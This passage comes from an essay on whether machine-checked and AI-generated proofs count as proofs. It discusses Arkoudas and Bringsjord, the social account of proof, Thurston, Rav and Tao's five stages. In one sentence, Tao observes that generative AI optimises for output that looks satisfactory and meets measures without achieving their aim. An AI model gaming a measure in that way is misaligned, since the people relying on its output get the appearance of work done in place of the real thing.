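Duede and Davey think the argument works because Appel and Haken knew what the computer was doing, and could in principle have said at any moment which configuration it was testing and how. Burge contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow, much like Tymoczko's Simon. A long record of success would give people good grounds to believe the genius, but not an a priori right to do so. This fits a little awkwardly with Burge's view that people can rely on a mathematician's word without knowing the proof, since a schoolchild who hears of Pythagoras' theorem does not follow the reasoning either.

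The case of the genius matters for AI. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to recognise which networks can be four-coloured and has never been wrong. If it approved every case in a proof, people would have strong evidence for the theorem, but only the kind they have for a weather forecast, because nobody could say how it reached its answers. The same would be true if Claude had merely announced that the Riemann hypothesis holds. But if the AI system also writes out a formal proof, people can run a checking program on it and say at any moment which inference the program is examining and under which rule. Duede and Davey conclude that people can come to know a theorem a priori in this way, even if nobody understands how the proof came about and nobody could ever read it.

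Duede also co-wrote the December 2026 article that called the Riemann proof an empty triumph. The two positions are compatible only if people can know a theorem a priori without having the independent reasons that De Toffoli and Duede want proofs to provide.

### Finding a proof and checking it

In a related argument from 2007, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord blamed the worry about computer proofs partly on a confusion between searching for a proof and checking it. The search may need enormous programs written for one theorem, and these may contain errors. But if the search produces a complete formal proof, one small, fixed program can check it, and nobody has to trust the programs that found it. Similarly, whether a finished sudoku grid is correct doesn't depend on how the solver filled it in.

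Arkoudas and Bringsjord's main example was Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, whose readers do not have to trust any program written specially for it. The hardware is also less of a problem, because people need to examine only one device that carries out one simple procedure, whereas proving that an arbitrary chip works correctly is hard.

Arkoudas and Bringsjord argue that the knowledge people gain from a machine-checked proof is a priori. They begin with a person who checks a formal proof by hand and, much as in Turing's analysis of computation, has unlimited time, paper, ink and patience. The person compares each line with the rules and finds no mistake. If this gives a priori knowledge when the proof has a hundred lines, it is hard to say at what length it would stop doing so. The procedure does not depend on who or what carries it out, so a machine's check should give people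 the same kind of knowledge.

One difficulty is that a formal statement can be too long for anyone to take in, and it seems strange to know something one cannot grasp. Arkoudas and Bringsjord answer that a person can know such a statement by description, as "the statement established by the proof I just checked". This knowledge is limited, but people rarely need it in the famous cases, because the Riemann hypothesis and the four-colour theorem are short statements, however long their proofs may be.

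Arkoudas and Bringsjord also hold that a formal proof establishes only that the theorem follows from the axioms. Whether anyone knows the axioms a priori is a separate question, and it arises in the same way for a two-line proof.

### Whether this is only testimony

In 1993 Burge held that somebody who learns a theorem from a mathematician can know it a priori, as the mathematician does. By 2013, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded this as a large mistake. Begby explains Burge's reason. A person may need to see a diagram to understand a fact of geometry, but once they understand it, their belief no longer depends on having seen the diagram. By contrast, when they rely on testimony, the fact that somebody told them is part of what supports the belief, and they learn that fact through their senses.

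A program's output seems closer to the testimony than to the diagram. Someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the code would be relying on the fact that a program gave a certain output on a certain occasion. If Burge's correction applies to a teacher's word, it seems to apply here too. Burge still held that the empirical part may be minor in many cases, and Begby thinks it is futile to ask further whether such mixed knowledge is a priori or a posteriori.

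Arkoudas and Bringsjord found Burge's view of testimony implausible and never relied on it. They can point out that their patient human checker must also look at the last line and see that it contains no mistake. But this answer raises the same difficulty for them as it did for Detlefsen and Luker. If relying on sight makes no difference to whether a check is a priori, the machine's check and the long check by hand are both a priori, and if it does make a difference, neither is.

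Philosophers still disagree about whether computer proofs can give us a priori knowledge. Wong argues that people can gain a priori knowledge from computers and from testimony. Mark McEvoy has claimed that computer calculations can be a priori proofs even when they contain too many steps for anyone to survey. Johansen and Misfeldt argue in *Computers as a Source of A Posteriori Knowledge in Mathematics* that his defence of this claim fails.

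The claim that a checked proof is a proof is about the list of statements, so it depends little on the dispute over whether a person who learns of the proof has "mere testimony" for it. That phrase also describes the person's position poorly, since a sceptic can repeat the check, as McBurnett did with the October proofs.

### Whether informal proofs indicate formal ones

The mathematician Yehuda Rav criticized the standard view in 1999 and Azzouni's version of it in 2007. He argued that much mathematical reasoning depends on what the words mean. Someone who works with groups or surfaces takes steps specific to that subject, which depend on knowing what groups or surfaces are like. A formal system has only rules for handling symbols, so formalizing a proof breaks its link to the things it was about. If Rav is right, a formal proof is a different object with a matching conclusion, and it does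 not inherit the standing of the informal proof.

Azzouni partly gave way in 2009, when he dropped the phrase "derivation-indicator" and wrote instead of inference packages, bundles of assumptions about a topic that people apply all at once without spelling them out. In the chessboard puzzle, for example, people see at once that every domino covers one square of each colour. This is close to Rav's picture of how mathematicians think. But Azzouni kept the formal proof as the standard. He argued that mathematicians would stop accepting an informal proof if it became clear that no formal proof could reproduce its inferences.

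The experience of formalization supports Azzouni on that point. Gonthier and Hales's team each turned a long argument that people had written with maps or spheres in mind into a complete formal proof. Bryant and colleagues even expressed the colouring idea in clauses for a SAT solver. These cases show that a formal system can confirm inferences even when the person who made them was thinking about something other than symbols, but they don't refute Rav's observation about meaning.

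Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, raises a difficulty that no amount of successful formalization removes. If an informal proof works by showing that a suitable formal proof exists, something has to establish that existence claim, which is itself mathematical. If this takes another informal proof, the same question arises about that proof, and so on without end. So some informal reasoning must be able to establish a conclusion in its own right.

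Larvor's objection weakens the argument from informal proofs to formal ones more than it weakens the conclusion that a correctly checked proof is a proof. When Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs to argue that a formal proof exists, because we already have it. But defenders of the view can no longer say that informal proofs were only signs of formal ones. A formal proof still meets a clear definition and guarantees its conclusion if the axioms are true. That is a good reason to call it a proof, though it doesn't rule out other kinds.

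### Proving the wrong theorem

Arkoudas and Bringsjord remark that a proof, like a computer program, is correct only relative to what people wanted from it. A proof can have no errors and still be the wrong proof, because nobody asked about its conclusion.

For example, a formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem that did not require the outside force to stay smooth would have an easy proof, and the kernel would rightly accept it. The theorem would be true, but it would not solve the prize problem.

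A defender has to accept this objection in full, and can do so without giving up the view. A checked proof proves only its formal statement, so that statement and the definitions it uses must still be surveyable. Reading them is usually far less work than reading the proof, though a reader can still misjudge what they mean.

The defence also does not cover everything that an AI system writes. Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue that proofs by language models are harder to check than human ones, so people cannot supply a missing justification by checking them. One can accept this about informal proofs by AI systems, including many of OpenAI's October manuscripts, and still hold that a formally checked proof is secure.

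### Theorems with a price

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician who lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, went much further than Arkoudas and Bringsjord. In *Theorems for a Price* (1993), he predicted that mathematicians would stop insisting on certainty. The prediction grew out of a method he had developed with Herbert Wilf for proving identities, which are statements that two expressions are always equal.

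A simple example is the fact that the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to 2ⁿ. Write C(n, k) for the k-th number in the row, and divide it by 2ⁿ to get F(n, k) = C(n, k)/2ⁿ. The claim is now that the F(n, k) add up to 1 for every n. The method looks for a second expression G such that

F(n+1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k+1) − G(n, k).

Here G(n, k) = −C(n, k−1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ works, which follows from the rule that each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it. The terms on the right-hand side cancel when added up over all k, so the sum does not change from one row to the next. It is 1 in row 0, so it is 1 in every row. A computer can find G, and anyone can check the result by routine algebra.

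For complicated identities, the search for G leads to a huge system of linear equations containing the symbol n, which can take too much computation to solve. The system is much easier to solve for particular values of n. It normally has more equations than unknowns, so solutions for several values of n would be an unlikely accident if the identity were false. Zeilberger called this "almost certainty" for a tiny fraction of the computation.

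Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from about the year 2100 on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper would report that the conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999 and that settling it would cost ten billion dollars. Zeilberger thought mathematicians could rely on such a theorem as long as they stated its price. A result that depends on one theorem with price p and another with price q would have price p + q. He expected that mathematicians would eventually stop keeping track of the prices. He also thought that paying for certainty about an identity would be a waste of money unless the identity was known to imply the Riemann hypothesis.

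When a journal reprinted the essay in 1994, George Andrews, who had gratefully used Zeilberger's method, replied that there was "not one scintilla of evidence" for the prediction. He asked for a computer-discovered identity that mattered outside the study of identities and was too complicated for the method to prove.

Like Arkoudas and Bringsjord, Zeilberger holds that human reading is dispensable, but he also drops the requirement of a formal check. In *Opinion 189*, Zeilberger (2024) deplored the use of proof assistants to prolong a "Euclidean" obsession with rigour. He argued that most short statements have very long proofs, so anything a person or a machine can prove completely must be trivial.

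De Toffoli (2024), in *Proofs for a Price*, expected the opposite. She observed that computers had mostly helped mathematicians find rigorous proofs, and that the traditional way of checking proofs fell short of certainty. In 2013 Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, discovered that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was false. De Toffoli proposed that proof assistants could help where colleagues are too tired or too busy to check, though she warned that it is hard to put an argument into a form a computer can check. Zeilberger conceded that she was right about the near future but kept his hopes for the longer term.

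Events since then support De Toffoli. Formalizing a proof used to be so expensive that almost nobody did it, but in September 2026 an AI model formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Certainty has become cheaper, whereas Zeilberger's forecast depends on it becoming more expensive. The October manuscripts that came without formal proofs may be the nearest thing to his priced theorems. They are probably true, and somebody could estimate the cost of making sure. But people think somebody should pay that cost soon, and they do not build on the results as if an estimate were enough.

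### Nguyen's reply to the Fields medallists

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They argued that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that AI companies were endangering it by racing to solve open problems. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied within days. His reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

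Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he argues that what counts as a valid proof has always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometrical constructions to symbolic calculation, then to numerical algorithms, computer-assisted proofs, and arguments that no individual can absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He sees proofs by AI systems as the next step. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, since every expert has to choose what to learn in depth. He concludes that formally checked theorems from a machine add to what mathematicians can use.

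This last point is strong. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. A correctly checked proof of the hypothesis would remove that assumption from all of them, whether or not anyone could follow the proof.

Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that nature is full of things people do not fully understand, and that if mathematical truths hold independently of human minds, people should welcome a machine that can find and confirm them. He compares the loss of old skills with the measurement of longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge but now requires no expertise because of satellite navigation.

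The comparison with a satellite receiver is weaker than it looks. The user needs no expertise, but the engineers who designed the system know why it gives the right position. When the Riemann proof appeared, nobody had that kind of understanding of it. The classification is not a precedent for this, because each of its parts had specialists who could explain it. Nguyen's history shows that mathematicians have accepted new kinds of proof before, and that critics who treat the present standard as eternal are mistaken. However, on this view a checked formal proof is a proof whatever people think of it, while an appeal to changing standards makes its status depend on what mathematicians come to accept.

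## The view that a proof is what mathematicians have tested and accepted

On the social account of proof, any written argument, old or new, counts as a proof only once other mathematicians have tested it and found that it holds up. Venkatesh's description of a proof as "an argument compelling consensus" comes close to this view.

The best-known version of the account comes from three computer scientists arguing about software. In the 1970s many researchers hoped to make programs reliable through program verification, which means proving that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that verification would fail because nobody would test such proofs the way mathematicians test theirs.

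### How a theorem comes to be trusted

De Millo and colleagues begin by pointing out how often good mathematicians are wrong. Besides Kempe's mistake, they mention Rademacher's supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Time* magazine announced in 1945. They also describe American and Japanese topologists who proved contradictory results about the same object. The two groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then reached the American answer by a different proof, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its result.

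On this account, a proof is first of all a message to other mathematicians. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it interesting and believable, the mathematician writes it up, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers restate the argument in their own terms, generalise it and use the theorem in other work, and at each stage somebody may notice a mistake. The philosopher Imre Lakatos showed that mathematicians spent almost two hundred years reformulating Euler's formula, which the four-colour proof relies on. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing into set theory in 1964, hardly anyone understood his proof. Others then connected it with familiar ideas in logic and algebra, and by 1979 graduate students were learning it as routine.

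Lipton made the same point thirty years later with Szemerédi's theorem, which is about evenly spaced numbers. Few people read the very complex original proof, but mathematicians found its lemmas useful and have since proved the theorem in several completely different ways.

Reading and restating an argument can expose a mistake in it, whereas using a theorem mainly tests whether its statement is true. Kempe's theorem survived all later use although his proof was wrong. The Riemann hypothesis also did very well in use without a proof. In a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), the computer scientist W. D. Maurer remarked that mathematicians derived results from it and went on as if those results were true. Use alone therefore cannot distinguish a theorem from a well-supported conjecture, so the social account needs people who examine the argument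 itself.

### Why nobody would read a verification

De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would do this for a program verification. A verification of even a small program can run to dozens of pages and contain no idea worth telling a colleague. They also noted that programs change constantly, and saw no reason why a proof about one version should carry over to the next, or to any other program. A researcher would therefore gain nothing from reading someone else's verification. "No community could develop," they wrote, and people would have to believe verifications on faith or not at all.

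They also imagined a fully automatic verifier. A programmer feeds in 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the code matches the formal specification, but not whether it is safe or what it will do in conditions the specification doesn't cover. Specifications begin as informal ideas of what a program should do, and no formal proof can show that a specification expresses those ideas correctly.

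Maurer compared the machine to a compiler. People used to translate programs into machine instructions by hand, but when compilers took over, they came to trust the compiler and stopped reading its output. He agreed that checking a specification against what users want is informal work, but he thought the formal and informal parts were both necessary. He also hoped for a compendium of machine-checked mathematics, like the great reference works of chemistry. De Millo and colleagues replied that they knew of no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as ordinary testing. Maurer had described working out, while driving home, why a short sorting program always stops. They answered that he had enjoyed the problem because the program was compact and interesting, and they doubted he would do the same for a report-writing program inside accounting software.

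Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that its correctness was not "to be decided by a general election". This is a good objection to the claim that acceptance makes an argument a proof. If it did, Kempe's argument would have been a proof until Heawood pointed out a mistake that had been there all along. But De Millo and colleagues wrote mostly about confidence, and they said that other mathematicians correct errors, which assumes that an accepted argument can be wrong. Lamport's objection does not refute this weaker social account, which explains what entitles people to rely on a proof. Commenting later on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport granted that the three had made "some excellent observations", but thought that they had compared sensible engineers with only the most naive supporters of verification,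 though he added that there had been quite a few of those supporters.

### Fetzer's attack on both sides

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that De Millo and colleagues were right to reject program verification, but for the wrong reasons. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by the logician Jon Barwise (1989), sets out both parts of the argument. Fetzer first objected that De Millo and colleagues had confused proofs with sketches of proofs. For him a real proof is a formal one, most of what journals print is a sketch, and the social process only helps to determine which sketches correspond to real proofs. This is close to the standard view of informal proofs, in which the community helps to identify proofs but does not determine what a proof is.

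People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how it will behave only from experience. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter in Communications of the ACM's *Editorial Process Verification*. They said he had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had promised one. Hoare had indeed written that programming was an exact science in which deductive reasoning could, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running a program.

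Barwise's more useful answer was that applied mathematics always proves theorems about a model, and the conclusions hold in the world as far as the model fits. Computers fit their models unusually well, because people design them to. He expected worse trouble with a system's users and surroundings, which are much harder to model. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument refutes only the view that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, still test its speed, the assumptions left in the proof and whether its functions do what they intended. When other researchers tested CompCert, a verified compiler, they found faults only in its unverified parts.

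Proof assistants are also programs on physical machines, so Fetzer's argument applies to them. In their case it amounts to Tymoczko's point that people who rely on a computer depend partly on experience.

Barwise also thought that Fetzer had mistaken a model of proof for proof itself. Mathematicians wrote proofs for thousands of years before logicians defined formal ones. Logicians have also defined many different formal systems, and these cannot all be what "proof" really means. Barwise gave the example of an argument in which a mathematician proves one case and observes that the others follow by symmetry. He knew of no formal system with a general rule for this. Proof assistants now let users take such a step, but the user has to prove that the symmetry holds. That supports Barwise's claim that formal proofs only model what mathematicians do, though it also shows that the model can be very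 good.

### Different communities, different standards

In a letter published in *Too Much Debate?* (Communications of the ACM, 2010), De Millo and Lipton called *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, the definitive history of this dispute. MacKenzie found that people who all demanded proof wanted different things. Mathematicians wanted a rigorous argument that convinces specialists. Logicians had defined formal proof to study it, and few of them wrote such proofs in quantity. Verification researchers adopted the logicians' definition but gave the work to machines, because proofs about programs were too long and tedious for people. American security agencies encouraged this because they feared attackers who would deliberately look for the one case that testers had missed.

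The difference became a legal issue in Britain. The Ministry of Defence had promoted VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, as having a mathematically proved design. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to VIPER, sued in 1991, arguing that no such proof existed. The dispute was over whether mathematical reasoning that people had only partly formalized counted as a proof. The company went into liquidation before a court could decide. Avra Cohn of Cambridge, who had worked on the formal part with a proof assistant, had already warned in print against exaggerating what such proofs cover. A British defence standard from 1991 listed "formal proof" and "rigorous argument" separately.

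MacKenzie's findings complicate the social account by raising the question of whose acceptance counts. The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the Riemann proof within a day, when number theorists could not yet follow it. Anyone who says "the community" has accepted a proof has to say which community, and what its members examined.

### What became of the prediction

In 2010 Moshe Vardi, the editor of the journal that had published the 1979 article, called it misguided in hindsight. De Millo and Lipton stood by it in a letter that year. They pointed out that there were still no human-written proofs of real systems, and no formal specifications of Windows 7 or of the thousands of iPhone apps people downloaded every day. Both points were fair, but the first was about proofs that people write without a machine. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan had reported in *Social processes, program verification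 and all that* (2009) that researchers had used proof assistants to verify optimising compilers, hardware components and parts of operating systems.

Asperti and colleagues also explain why length had not been the obstacle that De Millo and colleagues expected. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that formally proving one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand pages from set theory and elementary analysis, and a nearly inconceivable length from first principles. But once a proof assistant has checked a lemma, later proofs can cite it in a single line instead of starting from first principles again.

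De Millo and colleagues acknowledged that a verifier might read someone else's proof in order to "use or borrow or swipe something from it", and shared libraries exist for that purpose. Users of the proof assistant Isabelle have published in a refereed archive since 2004. Lean's users began a common library, Mathlib, in 2017, and it has grown to well over a million lines. Its maintainers review contributions in public, argue about definitions and ask for more general lemmas. Somebody is likely to notice a slightly wrong definition when they cannot prove a familiar fact from it. Formal mathematics has therefore acquired much of the testing that De Millo and colleagues thought it could never have.

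In the 1979 article, De Millo and colleagues advised programmers to build general structures, so that any gain in a structure's reliability would benefit everything made from it. A proof assistant's kernel is such a structure. Each proof that people check with it also tests the same small program, and others write independent checkers to compare with it. The resulting trust carries over to each new proof, which is why people could accept the Riemann proof so quickly.

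The social testing of correctness has largely moved from the individual proof to the checker, the library and the statement. The Riemann proof received this kind of testing, but when people accepted it, nobody had yet restated the argument, tried its ideas on another problem or found a simpler route to the result. Hadari and Koberda (2026) observe in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that the community could publicly explain why it accepted the theorem, which they distinguish from explaining why the argument works. De Toffoli and Duede report that many mathematicians also resented AI companies for announcing breakthroughs before the community had reviewed them.

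Mathlib and the Riemann proof are both written in Lean, but people have discussed and rewritten Mathlib for years, while the proof arrived all at once. The proof matches almost exactly what De Millo and colleagues described in 1979 as a verification, an enormous text that nobody reads and a machine checks. They were wrong only in thinking that nobody could have good reason to believe the machine's result.

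### A certified proof that nobody has used

Some of OpenAI's October results have formal proofs that a kernel has accepted but no mathematician has used. If acceptance by mathematicians is what makes an argument a proof, these are not yet proofs. Under the weaker form of the social account, people may rely on them now if somebody has compared the formal statement with the intended one, because many others have tested the checker. The weaker form is more plausible. De Millo and colleagues themselves cite an estimate by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and say that most of these get no attention. A rule that excludes unused machine proofs would also exclude much of the human literature, and an ignored paper has usually been checked less thoroughly than a formal proof.

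An unused theorem may be certain, but nobody has found out whether its lemmas help elsewhere, whether it generalises or whether it connects with anything people already know. De Millo and colleagues think a theorem becomes part of mathematics through the work of finding these things out, which a proof assistant's kernel does not do.

The social account can disagree with the demand for surveyability about the same proof, because it concerns what a community has actually done with a proof rather than what a human could do with it. A patient expert could in principle survey Masullo's proof, but mathematicians had not accepted it. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof, yet the theorem has passed nearly every test on De Millo and colleagues' list, since other people have rebuilt the proof and extended its method. The Riemann proof could have a similar history without ever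 becoming surveyable as a whole.

De Millo and colleagues assumed that people would do the testing. But AI agents like those that found the Navier–Stokes proof could also restate, generalise and re-prove each other's theorems. If testing matters only because it exposes mistakes, their work could count, although copies of one model may miss the same mistakes. However, mathematicians also come to understand a proof when they restate it in their own terms, and agents cannot do that for them.

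## The view that understanding is the purpose of mathematics

Some mathematicians hold that the purpose of mathematics is this kind of understanding. They can accept that a formal proof nobody has read is a proof and makes the theorem certain, and still think that most of the work remains to be done. They usually quote William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 for his work in geometry and argued for this view in 1994, in a dispute that had little to do with computers.

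### Thurston's answer to Jaffe and Quinn

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn worried that mathematicians were picking up the habits of theoretical physicists, who publish intuitive arguments and leave the testing to others. They compared proof to laboratory experiment, because proof makes a claim reliable and the search for it often turns up something unexpected. They would allow speculation but wanted authors to label it, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and to leave a major share of the credit to whoever supplied the proof.

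Otherwise, they warned, a field could die. When a famous mathematician claims a theorem based on a sketch of a proof, anyone who fills in the details does hard work for little credit, so people stay away. One of their examples was a theorem of Thurston's about three-dimensional spaces. They wrote that he had never fully published the proof and that for many investigators his claim was "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

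In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He refused to start by asking how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of proving them. He remarked that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they really wanted understanding rather than a list. He thought the four-colour controversy likewise reflected a wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubt about whether the theorem was true.

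That reading fits Stewart's complaint about a monstrous coincidence, but it leaves out the doubts about reliability that Deligne voiced and that later led Robertson and colleagues to build their own proof. In 1976 some mathematicians felt they had neither the certainty nor the understanding they wanted.

Thurston illustrated what he meant by understanding with the derivative, which can be thought of as the slope of a curve, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or what the function looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. He remembered learning each of these as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. The differences start to disappear once people translate them into precise definitions, so a reader who knows only the definition misses most of what an expert knows.

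He wanted mathematicians to write clearer proofs, so that any weakness would be easy to spot, and he insisted that he was not asking for lower standards of proof. He also expected programs for writing formal proofs to become ordinary tools for mathematicians. In 1994 he called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". That is no longer true, but his argument never depended on formal proofs being scarce.

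### How Thurston emptied a field

Thurston's evidence came largely from his own career. His first subject was foliations, which are ways of filling a space with thin layers, like the pages of a book. He proved several dramatic theorems quickly, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained, but his papers recorded his conclusions without the background he had used to reach them, so newcomers found them very hard to learn from. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and, because their careers depended on it, to prove theorems of their own.

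Thurston took a different approach when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that they all have a certain geometric structure, and proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. He then put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. He mailed lecture notes to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, while the reverse was true of other parts. He was slow to publish theorems he could prove, which left other people room to prove them. By 1994 the field was thriving and others had published different proofs of his result. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by another method, as Thurston had thought likely.

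Both accounts come from Thurston, who was at the centre of each case, and the cases differ in more than the quality of the explanations. Jaffe and Quinn had seen the second case as a roadblock. Still, both sides agreed that the way mathematicians give credit can drive people out of a field. Jaffe and Quinn thought the people who stay most need a complete written proof, while Thurston thought they most need a way of thinking. The Riemann proof of November 2026 is more reliable than anything Jaffe and Quinn could have asked for, but on the day it appeared hardly anyone could learn a way of thinking from it.

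Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, answered that Thurston had described the understanding a teacher wants to give students. They said this is enough to appreciate a subject but usually not to develop it further, which requires the detailed papers. They also warned Thurston that, as a mathematician of extraordinary power, he should not judge other people's needs by his own. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe on the basis of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out in December 1993 that the details were still inconclusive. The experts were right about the main ideas, but the proof was incomplete until Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the gap the following year.

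### What Pythiagora would leave out

In his 1999 essay "Why Do We Prove Theorems?", Yehuda Rav asked what mathematicians would lose if they no longer needed proofs to find out what is true. In his thought experiment, which Enayat retells, a mathematician can type any properly stated problem into a machine called Pythiagora, and it immediately answers "true" or "false". Church and Turing showed that no such machine can exist, but Rav only needed to suppose it. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians with such a machine could stop proving things and just check their conjectures on it.

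Rav thought that this would destroy much of mathematics, because a proof contains far more than its theorem, including methods, constructions, distinctions between concepts and links to other problems. *Proofs as bearers of mathematical knowledge* (Hanna and Barbeau, 2010) takes its title from his claim that the knowledge lies in the proofs rather than the theorems. Mathematicians often look for a second proof of a theorem that nobody doubts, because the new proof may connect two fields, drop an unnecessary assumption or introduce a technique that works elsewhere.

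The history of the four-colour theorem supports Rav's view. If Francis Guthrie could have asked Pythiagora in 1852 whether the theorem was true, it would have answered "true", and nobody would have had a reason to invent Kempe chains or discharging. Kempe's proof was wrong, but mathematicians kept using its method. The Riemann proof is another example, since it builds on Stepanov's new proof of a result that was already known.

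But someone could reply that methods are valuable because they help solve further problems, and Pythiagora would solve those too. Rav's supporters would then have to say either that understanding is worth having for its own sake, or that people need it even when Pythiagora gives them the answers.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they would not know what to ask the machine. That is a good answer to Nguyen's remark that understanding is a luxury, but it does not show that mathematicians always need to understand a proof. They have used the Riemann hypothesis without a proof, though they needed to understand the statement and the mathematics around it.

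In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) gives an example of a proof that mattered more than its theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Few results follow from that fact. Number theorists value Wiles's proof because it showed the power of modularity, a set of ideas that now organises much of their subject. Srivastava imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that Fermat was right, but would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important.

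Enayat thinks that the AI systems of 2026 have made Rav's oracle look modest. These systems supply proofs as well as verdicts, and the proofs may contain methods that people can learn and reuse. So Rav's argument gives mathematicians a reason to study machine-generated proofs, rather than an objection to them as such.

### The declaration of 11 September

Three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration applying this view to AI companies. According to Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories, who decided that it was too urgent for wider consultation. They accepted that language models could now solve major open problems in many fields, but objected to the companies using these problems as benchmarks.

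The signatories compare famous open problems to landmarks or beacons. Solving one has usually required a new idea. Other mathematicians then discuss the idea and simplify it until it can be taught in a graduate or even an undergraduate course, and it may take decades or centuries to become a common tool. On this view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. The signatories feared that companies could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop by producing true-or-false verdicts faster and faster.

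The signatories allowed that an AI system might produce correct and new ideas, but thought that these would not come alive unless mathematicians developed them. They also objected that the companies rushed to announce solutions without writing them up properly, isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. And they were concerned about students, because a supervisor gives a student a problem partly to develop the student's research abilities, and a machine's answer does not develop those abilities.

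By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, drew attention to Tao's signature because Tao had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months before.

### Tao's five stages

Tao (2026) had set out the reasoning behind the word "proxy" in August, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to the July congress. The essay lists several goals of mathematics, including solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training the next generation. In the past, progress towards one goal usually brought progress towards the rest. Someone solving a hard problem would invent a technique, a group of researchers would form around it and train students in it, and eventually somebody would write the textbook. Mathematicians could therefore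 judge their progress by counting solved problems, and rarely had to say what else they wanted.

Tao argues that this no longer works, and cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He gives two reasons why AI makes the problem worse. Generative systems optimise for output that looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. And the AI industry makes money from achievements it can quote, such as solved problems.

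To find out what mathematicians want from problem solving, Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and corrects it each time it goes wrong. Pursued alone, it produces a flood of wrong proofs, as any mathematician with a public email address knows, so the proofs must also be verified. But then people may end up with verified proofs that nobody understands. He arrives at five stages:

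1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
4. The community digests it, which means that others accept it and work it into their own research.
5. The result enters the standard theory of its field. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students.

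AI systems and proof assistants have greatly sped up the first two stages. Tao expects AI to get better at the third, though a text can be so polished that the reader no longer notices which steps are hard. The last two stages are slow, and authors cannot complete them alone, however good their tools, because they consist of other people changing how they think. Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up faster than people can check them, write them up, referee them and put them into final form. A website that collects Paul Erdős's problems already showed signs of this. It held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had vouched for. Tao also warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and OpenAI released one three weeks later.

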